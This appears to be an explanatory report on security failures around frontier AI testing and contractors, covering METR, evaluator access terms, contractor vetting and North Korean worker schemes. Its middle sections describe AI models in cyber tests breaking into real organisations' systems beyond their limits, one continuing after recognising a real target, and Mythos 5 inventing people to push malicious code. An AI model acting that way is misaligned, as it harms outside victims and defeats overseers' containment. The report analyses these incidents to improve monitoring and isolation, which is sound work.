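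Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests and was used to seeing odd errors. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the usage. METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

The stolen key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. METR keeps the keys for unreleased models behind further controls. But its approved-device rules didn't stop someone from putting a working key on a server that METR didn't manage. METR has since clarified its policy on this and added spending alerts where it can.

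The incident in May came closer to sensitive material. METR received a tip that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might want access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weak points. In response, METR shut down nearly all its public services.

During the same period, METR had accidentally left a way for outsiders to query a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to hold only material from public models, but someone had mistakenly included some sensitive output. METR took the service down, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw to METR, which paid a reward. The hackers had briefly probed the service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

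METR deserves some credit for publishing both accounts. It showed them to several AI companies first, and they asked for minor wording changes. A developer that protects its unreleased model well can still lose control of test results through a much smaller organisation. That is another argument for on-site work, because transcripts that never leave the developer's computers can't end up in the wrong database at METR.

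### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

On-site work creates a different problem when managers disagree with employees and evaluators about what the two groups may tell each other. News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of sharing confidential information with METR.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of a leak to The Information and say they acted within the working norms of the time, when OpenAI encouraged its staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to METR about sensitive matters was part of his job.

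They also argue that the firings will make their former colleagues afraid to work openly with outsiders. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, takes the firings as evidence that companies can't be trusted to police themselves.

The dismissals are hard to judge without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's written rules said. A practice can be normal within a team and still break a rule that nobody had enforced before. OpenAI would have a reasonable complaint if the three passed on details with no bearing on safety, but if they gave METR what it needed to investigate an attack, dismissing them would look much more like punishment for cooperating.

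The risk of sharing a secret also depends on who receives it. METR had confidentiality rules and had handled several developers' secrets, so telling it something was much less dangerous than telling a competitor or a journalist. A company still can't let each employee decide which outsiders to trust. It could give employees who work with evaluators a written list of what they may share, and name someone who can answer questions about anything else within a day.

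### Do the terms protect secrets or the company?

Some safety researchers think OpenAI's November agreements restrict evaluators too much. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

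Apollo Research's evaluators can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. These restrictions might prevent an employee from mentioning an unrelated secret project. But OpenAI also learns who wants to talk, and after the October dismissals an employee with a serious concern might well keep quiet. A confidential channel to the board committee would give such employees another option.

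Keeping evaluators out of Slack is easier to defend. Years of messages could contain algorithmic insights from every team, and a company that divides up its research wouldn't give most of its own staff access to all of them. METR separates its projects for the same reason. OpenAI could instead let evaluators read the channels about the training run they are assessing, on OpenAI's devices, and record their searches. The evaluators might miss something in an unrelated channel, but they would have far more access than they have now.

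Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Some checking is reasonable because employees can be wrong, but OpenAI could decline to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo Research can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

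OpenAI's defence is that embedded evaluation is new. It told NPR that no standards exist for it yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge by AI companies.

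*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's wider plans, which Ahmad set out in September. OpenAI wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether OpenAI's teams followed their own conditions. OpenAI also wants assessors to have grey-box access when testing safeguards. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

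Giving the company time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes makes sense when the evaluator has found a way around a safeguard, because immediate publication would help attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that a team ignored its own safety conditions, since attackers couldn't exploit it and the delay would mainly help the company prepare its response. An agreement could allow, say, 90 days to fix a technical flaw and a week to check the facts in any other finding.

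The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations in general, though OpenAI may be right that nobody has written a standard for embedded work. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the particular features under evaluation. Charnock and colleagues point out that frameworks like this don't specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator can both cite AEF-1 and still disagree about whether being able to prompt the model is enough.

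AEF-1 could be more useful for disclosure than for settling those arguments. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare how much access each developer had given and see when one consistently refused something its rivals allowed. The comparison wouldn't show whether a particular redaction was justified. To check that, the developer could let an outsider bound by the same duty of secrecy as the evaluator read the redacted evidence and report whether it supports the published conclusion.

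## What happens when an evaluator's own systems fail?

The secrecy terms in evaluators' contracts don't protect anyone from the model under test. When an evaluator tests a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards, the evaluator's network may be the only thing keeping the model away from computers outside the test. In 2026 this barrier failed at the testing company Irregular, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

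The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The test network was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but it was connected. The models took login details and data from real organisations, and one version of Claude published harmful code that 15 outside systems ran. Nobody at Irregular or the developers seems to have intended this.

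### Who found out, and when

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims. Two of them hadn't noticed anything, and it couldn't immediately reach the third.

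Irregular learned of the fault in its own network from a customer, which had checked only because a competitor had disclosed a different failure. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). It also told the other affected developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Developer | How it found out | Public disclosure | What its models reached |
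|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July; a fourth incident in September | Real systems in seven test runs, the earliest in January |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | One real website |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | 5 August | One outside organisation's internal systems |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Three companies' systems, in May |

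Google had decided that it didn't need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). The company may have been bound by confidentiality, but as a result the public didn't hear about Google for another six weeks.

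Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some runs with internet access, including one that contained the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The other developers' counts could also be too low, and OpenAI's was based on Irregular's investigation, which was still going on.

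Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But assessing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a developer that ordered 5,000 simulations would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one incident.

### How the companies explain it

Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with its partner and says both companies missed checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration in the testing environment, according to Cyber Daily, and OpenAI gave the same cause. The wording matters because a misconfiguration, unlike a misunderstanding, can be one company's mistake.

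Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for these tests. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Lahav said Irregular fixed the problem the same day. The earliest known incidents happened about six months before anyone discovered the fault.

Irregular also says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Its customers are the AI developers, so this doesn't contradict the harm done to the organisations that the models attacked. Developers' weights and secrets don't seem to have been at risk. Anthropic says its tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive systems.

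Irregular's claim that the issue came from a single test scenario is harder to accept. In that scenario, Irregular's engineers invented a company whose name matched a real web address, and several models attacked the real site. But Anthropic's first three incidents each occurred in a different scenario, and only one involved the matching name. Irregular may mean that one scenario caused most of the trouble. The open connection was the wider fault, since a matching name would have done no harm in a sealed network.

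The supplier's mistake only partly explains what the models did. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. One model carried on after recognising that its target was a real company. Google, by contrast, doesn't consider its model's behaviour misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google says Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies.

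### Duties that nobody clearly held

Someone should have tested the isolation before each run. A short program that tried to open an outside website from inside the test network would have found the fault in seconds, even if models rarely exploited it. Irregular controlled the network, but Anthropic relied on it to contain a model that lacked its usual safeguards and could have asked for the test results.

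Time pressure may have contributed. Irregular says that developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest would have taken nearly half the available time even on a 72-hour schedule. That leaves little time to read transcripts, but there would still have been time for a connection test.

Log monitoring was another gap. Irregular points out that ordinary security software raises constant false alarms during these tests, because the task itself is to attack. Random spot checks wouldn't have helped much either, since someone who read 100 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 0.4 percent chance of opening one of the six. But a sealed test needs no outside connection except to the model, so any other outgoing traffic could set off an alarm, whether or not it looked malicious.

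Without live monitoring, nobody was in a position to stop a run, even though there were hours in which Irregular could have disconnected the network or Anthropic could have cut off the model. The published accounts don't identify anyone at either company who was responsible for doing so.

The accounts are also vague about who warned the victims. Anthropic says it contacted them itself. OpenAI says only that affected third parties "were notified". Irregular says it "ensured" they were notified, and Google says it "ensured" they "were made aware". Since models from several developers attacked the same site, its owner could have received several warnings, or none if each company assumed another would send one. An agreement made before testing could name one company to warn victims and set a deadline for doing so.

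Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta on 7 August questioning Meta's own containment, monitoring and process for authorising reduced safeguards. Directing these questions to Meta seems right, because the developer decides to remove the safeguards, which creates the need for a sealed network. Irregular was better placed to check the network, but Meta could have refused to supply the model until it saw proof that someone had checked it. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

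### One careless supplier, four developers

Irregular had strong credentials. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government, and notes that the company co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights. But that report is about preventing theft, whereas Irregular failed to contain a model. A developer that judged Irregular by its expertise in preventing theft could easily have missed its weakness in containment.

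Irregular exposed four developers' models to the internet through an ordinary setup mistake. Background checks on its staff wouldn't have helped, since the failure didn't require a bribe, a grudge or a stolen password. Criminals had to break in at Mercor, another supplier shared by several developers.

The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that this concentration is the real risk, though it wrongly includes the Hugging Face attack among Irregular's cases. Using separate suppliers would spread the risk more than reduce it. Suppose each testing company has a 5 percent chance of a serious setup failure in a year. If four developers share one company, there is a 5 percent chance that all four are exposed. If each uses a different company, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer is exposed rises to about 19 percent, but when this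 happens, usually only one is exposed. The average number of developers exposed is the same in both cases.

One advantage of sharing a supplier is that Anthropic's discovery led to a repair and a warning for everyone within days. With four separate suppliers, the other three might have had no reason to look for a fault. But simultaneous failures are worse if the developers then have no other qualified company to turn to, and few organisations can do this work.

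### When the internet access was deliberate

UK AISI had a different kind of failure in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify what the models were allowed to do on the open internet.

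UK AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, models took 19 actions that the institute hadn't authorized, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no harm from these actions, but said it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

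UK AISI recorded out-of-bounds actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. That is nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July review, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins and UK AISI counted any out-of-bounds action, including failed ones. Some of UK AISI's tasks were also set up wrongly, so the model believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. Still, the gap suggests that a low incident rate in one kind of test gives little assurance when the task or the model changes.

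UK AISI noticed the problem much sooner. The actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July its security team spotted unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It probably helped that the institute owned the machines, ran the tests and employed the people watching the network, so nobody had to work out which company should act. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which caught the activity only after it had happened. OpenAI says UK AISI told it on 3 August, six days after the alert.

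### What each organisation changed

Irregular disabled the faulty test and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching web address after the test is written. It promised a white paper on safe testing, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

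Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and that its earlier security drive had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

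- block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test;
- confirm that the task is solvable;
- state what the model may and may not touch;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Testers should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, as one was at Irregular, the model may treat real systems as part of the simulation. Even a clear instruction is only a partial safeguard. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns.

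OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices. Google said it had worked with its testing partner to adjust their procedures. Neither seems to have published rules as detailed as Anthropic's, and Meta's changes are even less clear.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and changes to test design, introduced with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of treating it as the default. Later in October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

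METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. It doesn't seem to have published its findings yet. UK AISI also planned to have METR review its incident. METR has a stake in the subject because it also tests models, although by the end of August its own initial scan had found no evidence that models had hacked outsiders during its evaluations.

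The changes didn't prevent another incident elsewhere. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October involving a different outside tester, Trajectory Labs. During an evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but they didn't reach any private data. This was an alignment evaluation, not a test of hacking ability, so rules written only for cybersecurity tests might not have covered it.

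## How are contractors vetted, and what does vetting miss?

Vetting means confirming who a worker is and looking for reasons not to trust them. An AI developer can vet its own employees directly, but for a vendor's workers it usually relies on the vendor's checks, and the vendor may be relying on someone else's.

### Who checks whom

A developer that hires a vendor normally checks the vendor as a business. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, describes how Amazon screens the data-labelling companies it recommends to cloud customers. Amazon looks at their cybersecurity and technology controls, and at whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Customers don't learn from these checks who the individual workers are.

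The vendor may use a recruiting or staffing firm to find people, as Mercor seems to have done when Katya answered Crossing Hurdles' advertisement. The firm signs up freelancers, and a freelancer may quietly pass the work to someone else. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* calls this "chain lengthening". The table, which is partly inferred from how these companies operate, shows how a developer loses track of the worker.

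| What the developer wants to know | Who is best placed to know | How the developer loses sight of it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whoever compared the worker with their documents | Someone else uses the account afterwards |
| Location | Whoever ships the laptop or runs the login system | A helper's home connection makes a foreign worker look local |
| Record | The firm that ordered the background check | The firm reports a pass without saying which countries or years it searched |
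| Other clients | The worker | Nobody asks, or the worker has no duty to answer |

Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 outside companies for data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Those three developers alone would account for 48 relationships with about 30 companies, which means many of the vendors must serve direct rivals. A freelancer who works through two vendors could also see two developers' plans without either vendor knowing.

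Banning outside work would be hard to justify when a project can end within days, as Katya's first one did. A developer could instead ask people on its most sensitive projects to declare any work for competitors, and pay them more if it wants them to give that work up.

### What PS-7 leaves to the contract

NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that includes the maintenance control MA-5, covers outside workers in control PS-7. The current text appears in FedRAMP's *External Personnel Security*, published by the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. An organisation must:

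- set personnel security requirements for external providers, including who is responsible for what;
- require providers to follow its personnel security policies;
- document the requirements;
- require providers to report when someone who holds its credentials, badges or system privileges transfers or leaves;
- monitor whether providers comply.

PS-7 leaves the choice of checks to the organisation, which decides whether providers must search criminal records, see identity documents in person or repeat the checks later. The organisation also decides whom a provider must notify of a departure, and how quickly. Tarleton State University's *PS-7* sets the deadline as "as soon as feasible", which would be hard to enforce against a slow provider. Under guidance for an older version, reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PS-7 Third-party Personnel Security*, organisations put their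 requirements in purchasing documents and define which departures providers must report. A developer gains very little by citing PS-7 in a contract without specifying these details.

Even a strict deadline for reporting departures wouldn't reveal a substitution. If a freelancer gives a login to a friend, the vendor's records still show the same person in the same job, so the vendor has nothing to report. The control also refers only to "external providers", so the contract should state that a vendor's staffing firm has the same duties.

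FedRAMP adds a rule that cloud providers must state any nationality requirements for each type of account, or state that there are none. This information would have been useful to request from Microsoft, which didn't mention its engineers in China in its security plan for the Defense Department.

### The North Korean remote-worker scheme

North Korea has thousands of IT workers who get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the state takes 85 to 90 percent of what they bring in. In July 2025 the FBI said these workers commonly find jobs through contract work, and warned that companies that outsource IT work are more vulnerable because they are less directly involved in hiring.

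The worker typically applies under a stolen American identity. The employer sends a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's home, but a paid helper in the United States receives it and keeps it online. The worker controls it from abroad, so the connection looks domestic. A home that holds several such machines is called a laptop farm. Christina Chapman, who ran one and has since been sentenced, also filled in identity forms for the workers (Fortune, 2025).

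Some helpers also posed as suppliers. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up companies with no employees or operations so that workers abroad would appear to work for real American businesses. Erick Prince used his company, Taggcar, to supply clients with "certified" IT workers who he knew were using false identities, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, from May. Any client that relied on Taggcar to vet these workers was relying on a participant in the fraud.

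The table covers these cases and three others. Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen identities to the workers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, and *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) gives the amount involved. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that John Kurrle, a defence contractor with a top secret clearance, lent out his identity.

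| Defendants | US companies affected | Money involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million in revenue | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, in separate cases | Nearly 70 | More than $1.2 million in revenue | 18 months each |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | More than $1.4 million forfeited | 60 months |
| The 14 people charged in October 2026 | About 70 | $3 million from employers | Two arrests; charges pending |
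| John Kurrle | Nine job offers from 88 applications | About $7,000 in restitution | Guilty plea; sentencing due in January 2027 |

Adding up the companies in the court cases would risk counting some twice, and the cases cover only the helpers investigators caught. Fortune (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 infiltrated companies in the year to mid-2025, up 220 percent from the year before. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, but the court cases make a figure in the hundreds believable.

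Employers lose more than the wages they pay these workers. Knoot's and Prince's schemes cost the victims over $1.5 million in audits and repairs, more than the workers had earned. The FBI also reports that workers have stolen data and extorted employers.

The helpers are becoming harder to find. In October 2024, investigators in the Wang case searched eight locations and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, about nine per location. In the October 2026 operation, investigators found about 187 devices across more than 40 suspected farms in Texas, fewer than five per farm. This fits the FBI's observation that the workers now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that one raid does less damage.

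### The nearest cases to an AI developer

In early 2024, someone in the Wangs' scheme took technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and some of the data was subject to US arms-export controls. The case closest to large language models is one of Kurrle's job offers, for a software engineer on a generative AI project for the US military. The company noticed on a video call that the person didn't match Kurrle's age or appearance, and ended the job before any work on the military contract. According to Kapko, the company had sent a laptop to Kurrle's home, and it paid for 32 hours of onboarding.

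There seems to be no publicly confirmed case at a leading AI developer or annotation vendor. This is fairly weak reassurance, because the Justice Department rarely names the victims in these cases.

The FBI says most of the workers must record their screens to show their managers what they did each day. They therefore almost always take data, even if they only want a salary. A locked-down remote desktop wouldn't stop this, because a worker can record on their own device, several connections away from the employer's laptop. An impostor working as an annotator would therefore probably copy every task they saw.

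### Annotation accounts for sale

People also rent and sell annotation accounts for reasons unrelated to North Korea. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance annotators, pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth more than one in Kenya. The worker can split the higher pay with the account's owner. One worker told AlgorithmWatch's undercover reporters that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half the pay.

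The reporters also invented a Spanish resident and answered a message from someone with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the invented resident's name. The sender used a connection that appeared to come from a home in Spain. Outlier sent a confirmation code to the Spanish phone and asked for photo identification. The reporters stopped there, so they didn't establish whether Outlier would have approved the account.

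The size of this market is uncertain. The person with the Kenyan number claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, but another seller took $100 from the reporters and never delivered one. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* cites better evidence from Scale's internal documents, which show that the company had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and had barred users in some countries from projects to reduce cheating. The reporters also found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts.

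Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every worker must pass identity verification and that it watches for suspicious behaviour afterwards. Verification doesn't help much against account renting, because an owner can pass honestly and then rent the account out. The monitoring seems to catch some renters. A man who said he managed a team of workers in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out why.

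Most people who rent accounts probably just want better pay. But a spy could rent one too, and neither the developer nor the vendor would know whose record to check.

### What a clean background check can mean

A background check searches for records attached to a name, so it can miss an applicant using someone else's identity. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) describes how the security training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker as an employee after four video interviews and a background check. The applicant was using a stolen American identity, so the check presumably examined the real person's clean record. KnowBe4 also matched the applicant's face to a photograph, but the photograph had come with the application.

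Checks on people who give their real names can fail too. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a map of data work flowing from 39 African countries, through subcontractors, to clients such as Meta and OpenAI. To check all these workers for criminal records, a vendor would have to search dozens of systems, some of which may be incomplete or closed to foreign companies. A vendor that searched only American records could truthfully report finding nothing, even if a worker had a criminal record at home.

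A check also covers only the past, and confirming a contractor's identity, however thoroughly, doesn't reveal a later decision to betray an employer. Abraham Lemma had been an IT contractor at the National Reconnaissance Office, the State Department and the Justice Department before he pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to spy for Ethiopia (Justice Department, *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia*, 2026). Employers also sometimes hire people despite a known record, as they did when they rehired the offenders who later deleted US government databases.

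### What each remedy would have caught

The FBI recommends most of the checks below. The judgements about particular cases are inferences from the court documents and press reports.

| Remedy | What it would probably have caught | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Live video, compared with an official photograph | The person posing as Kurrle, whom a video call did expose | A helper paid to appear on camera |
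| Shipping devices only to a verified address | Knoot's farm, if records placed the real "Andrew M." elsewhere | Kurrle, who received laptops at his own home |
| Repeat identity checks without notice | A rented account whose owner isn't available | An owner who is ready to log in when asked |
| A visit to the supplier's premises | The Wangs' companies, which had no staff | One false worker at a genuine firm |

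Combining several checks helps less than it seems to if one helper can pass them all. Kurrle had a genuine name, clearance and address. If he had appeared on camera too, the company with the military contract might have found nothing wrong. The FBI says that helpers now attend interviews, give fingerprints and take drug tests for the workers. An initial in-person check can therefore confirm the identity of someone who will never do the job.

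For this reason, the most useful repeat check compares the person now working with a photo taken at the first check. It must be unannounced, and it works best when the worker has to explain something they did that day, which a helper would struggle to do. The check may become less reliable over video. In an alert the FBI published in July 2026, several governments warned that the workers use AI to disguise their identities.

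Monitoring can catch people whom vetting misses. Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* describes a suspected North Korean worker who passed a company's hiring checks in August 2025 and received access to sensitive customer data. The company dismissed the worker within ten days, after its security systems flagged unusual activity. That is quick for such a case, but ten days is plenty of time to copy a set of training instructions.

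The timing of a background check may matter as much as its quality. The FBI advises companies to give no access to any system until the check is complete. That advice is easier to follow for a year-long engineering contract than for an annotation vendor that wants people to start 45 minutes after signing, as Mercor did with Katya.

### The case for lighter vetting

Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 people, according to the research blog beSpacific, while about 30,000 people work for Mercor each week. If a thorough check cost $100 and vendors repeated it every six months, the interval RAND recommends for employees who can access weights, the checks would cost $6 million a year for Mercor's weekly workforce and $140 million for Scale's whole pool. They would add about 1 percent to the labour cost of someone who works four hours a week at $85 an hour, but nearly half to that of someone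 who works the same hours at $2 an hour.

Honest workers would also bear much of the burden. Suppose 30 of 30,000 annotators are impostors, and a check catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag 27 impostors and about 600 honest people, so roughly 96 percent of the people flagged would be innocent. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false alarms, and that filtering by names associated with the scheme can harm the people whose identities North Korea stole. A vendor should at least have a person review each case before cutting off someone's income.

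More extensive vetting would also mean collecting more identity documents and interview recordings like those in the Mercor breach. An impostor could use them to apply for jobs in the workers' names.

In the same example, three impostors would remain, and any one of them could copy a document that every annotator can open. For most annotators, it seems better to spend money on splitting up projects so that each worker sees less, and on occasional live checks to discourage account renting, than on criminal record searches.

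The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues seem to have had similar priorities. Their agenda ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and includes vetting people for access to sensitive AI capabilities, but outside the top ten. Thorough vetting still makes sense for some people. A developer might have only a few dozen outside engineers and technicians who could reach its model weights, and it could meet each of them in person, check their records in every country where they have lived, and find out who else pays them.

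## How is a non-employee's access limited and switched off?

Even a contractor who passes every check should have access only to what the job requires, and only until the job ends. Developers can easily forget to close the account afterward, because leaving it open doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

### From the first request to the last review

Suppose a developer brings in a supplier's engineer for twelve weeks to speed up the software that runs its tests. An employee, usually called the sponsor, requests the engineer's access and is responsible for it. The sponsor can see whether the engineer is still working on the project, which the IT department normally can't. If the sponsor changes jobs, the developer should name a new sponsor or close the engineer's account.

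The sponsor also writes down a specific purpose, such as "speed up the test software" rather than "engineering support", which would justify almost any access. The IT department can use the purpose to decide which code the engineer needs, and a later reviewer can compare it with the engineer's permissions.

The IT department then creates an account that expires after twelve weeks. The end date keeps a forgotten account from staying open indefinitely, and if a forgotten renewal locks out someone who is still working, that person will quickly report it. Very short periods, however, require too many renewals. A developer with 300 contractors on 30-day accounts would have about 14 to approve every working day, and busy sponsors would soon approve them without looking. With 90-day accounts, there would be about five a day.

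Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, also recommends just-in-time access, which means granting a permission when someone needs it and letting it expire soon afterwards. An engineer who used a sensitive database for three hours a week would have access to it for less than 2 percent of the week. This suits occasional tasks better than work that needs the same files all day.

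The engineer works in a vendor environment, a computer system set aside for the supplier's staff. It should hold only what the job requires, and an attacker who takes over the engineer's account should not be able to reach the model weights from there. The system logs who signs in, which files they open and which models they use.

Finally, the sponsor regularly reviews the engineer's permissions and removes any the engineer no longer needs. Reviews are too slow to be the main way to catch departures. If they happen every 90 days, an account that someone forgets to close will stay open for about 45 days on average.

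### Claude Mythos Preview in a vendor environment

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release.

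Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendor environments and had found no evidence that the activity extended further, according to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. The company didn't name the vendor.

The rest came from Bloomberg's unnamed source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group belonged to a Discord channel for people who hunt for information about unreleased models. It combined one person's access as a worker at an Anthropic contractor with common internet research tools, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group guessed where the model was,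 using information about Anthropic's past practices from the Mercor breach, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic later published what looks like the outcome of its investigation in a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model without a person signing in.

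| Question | Anthropic in April | Bloomberg's reporting | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
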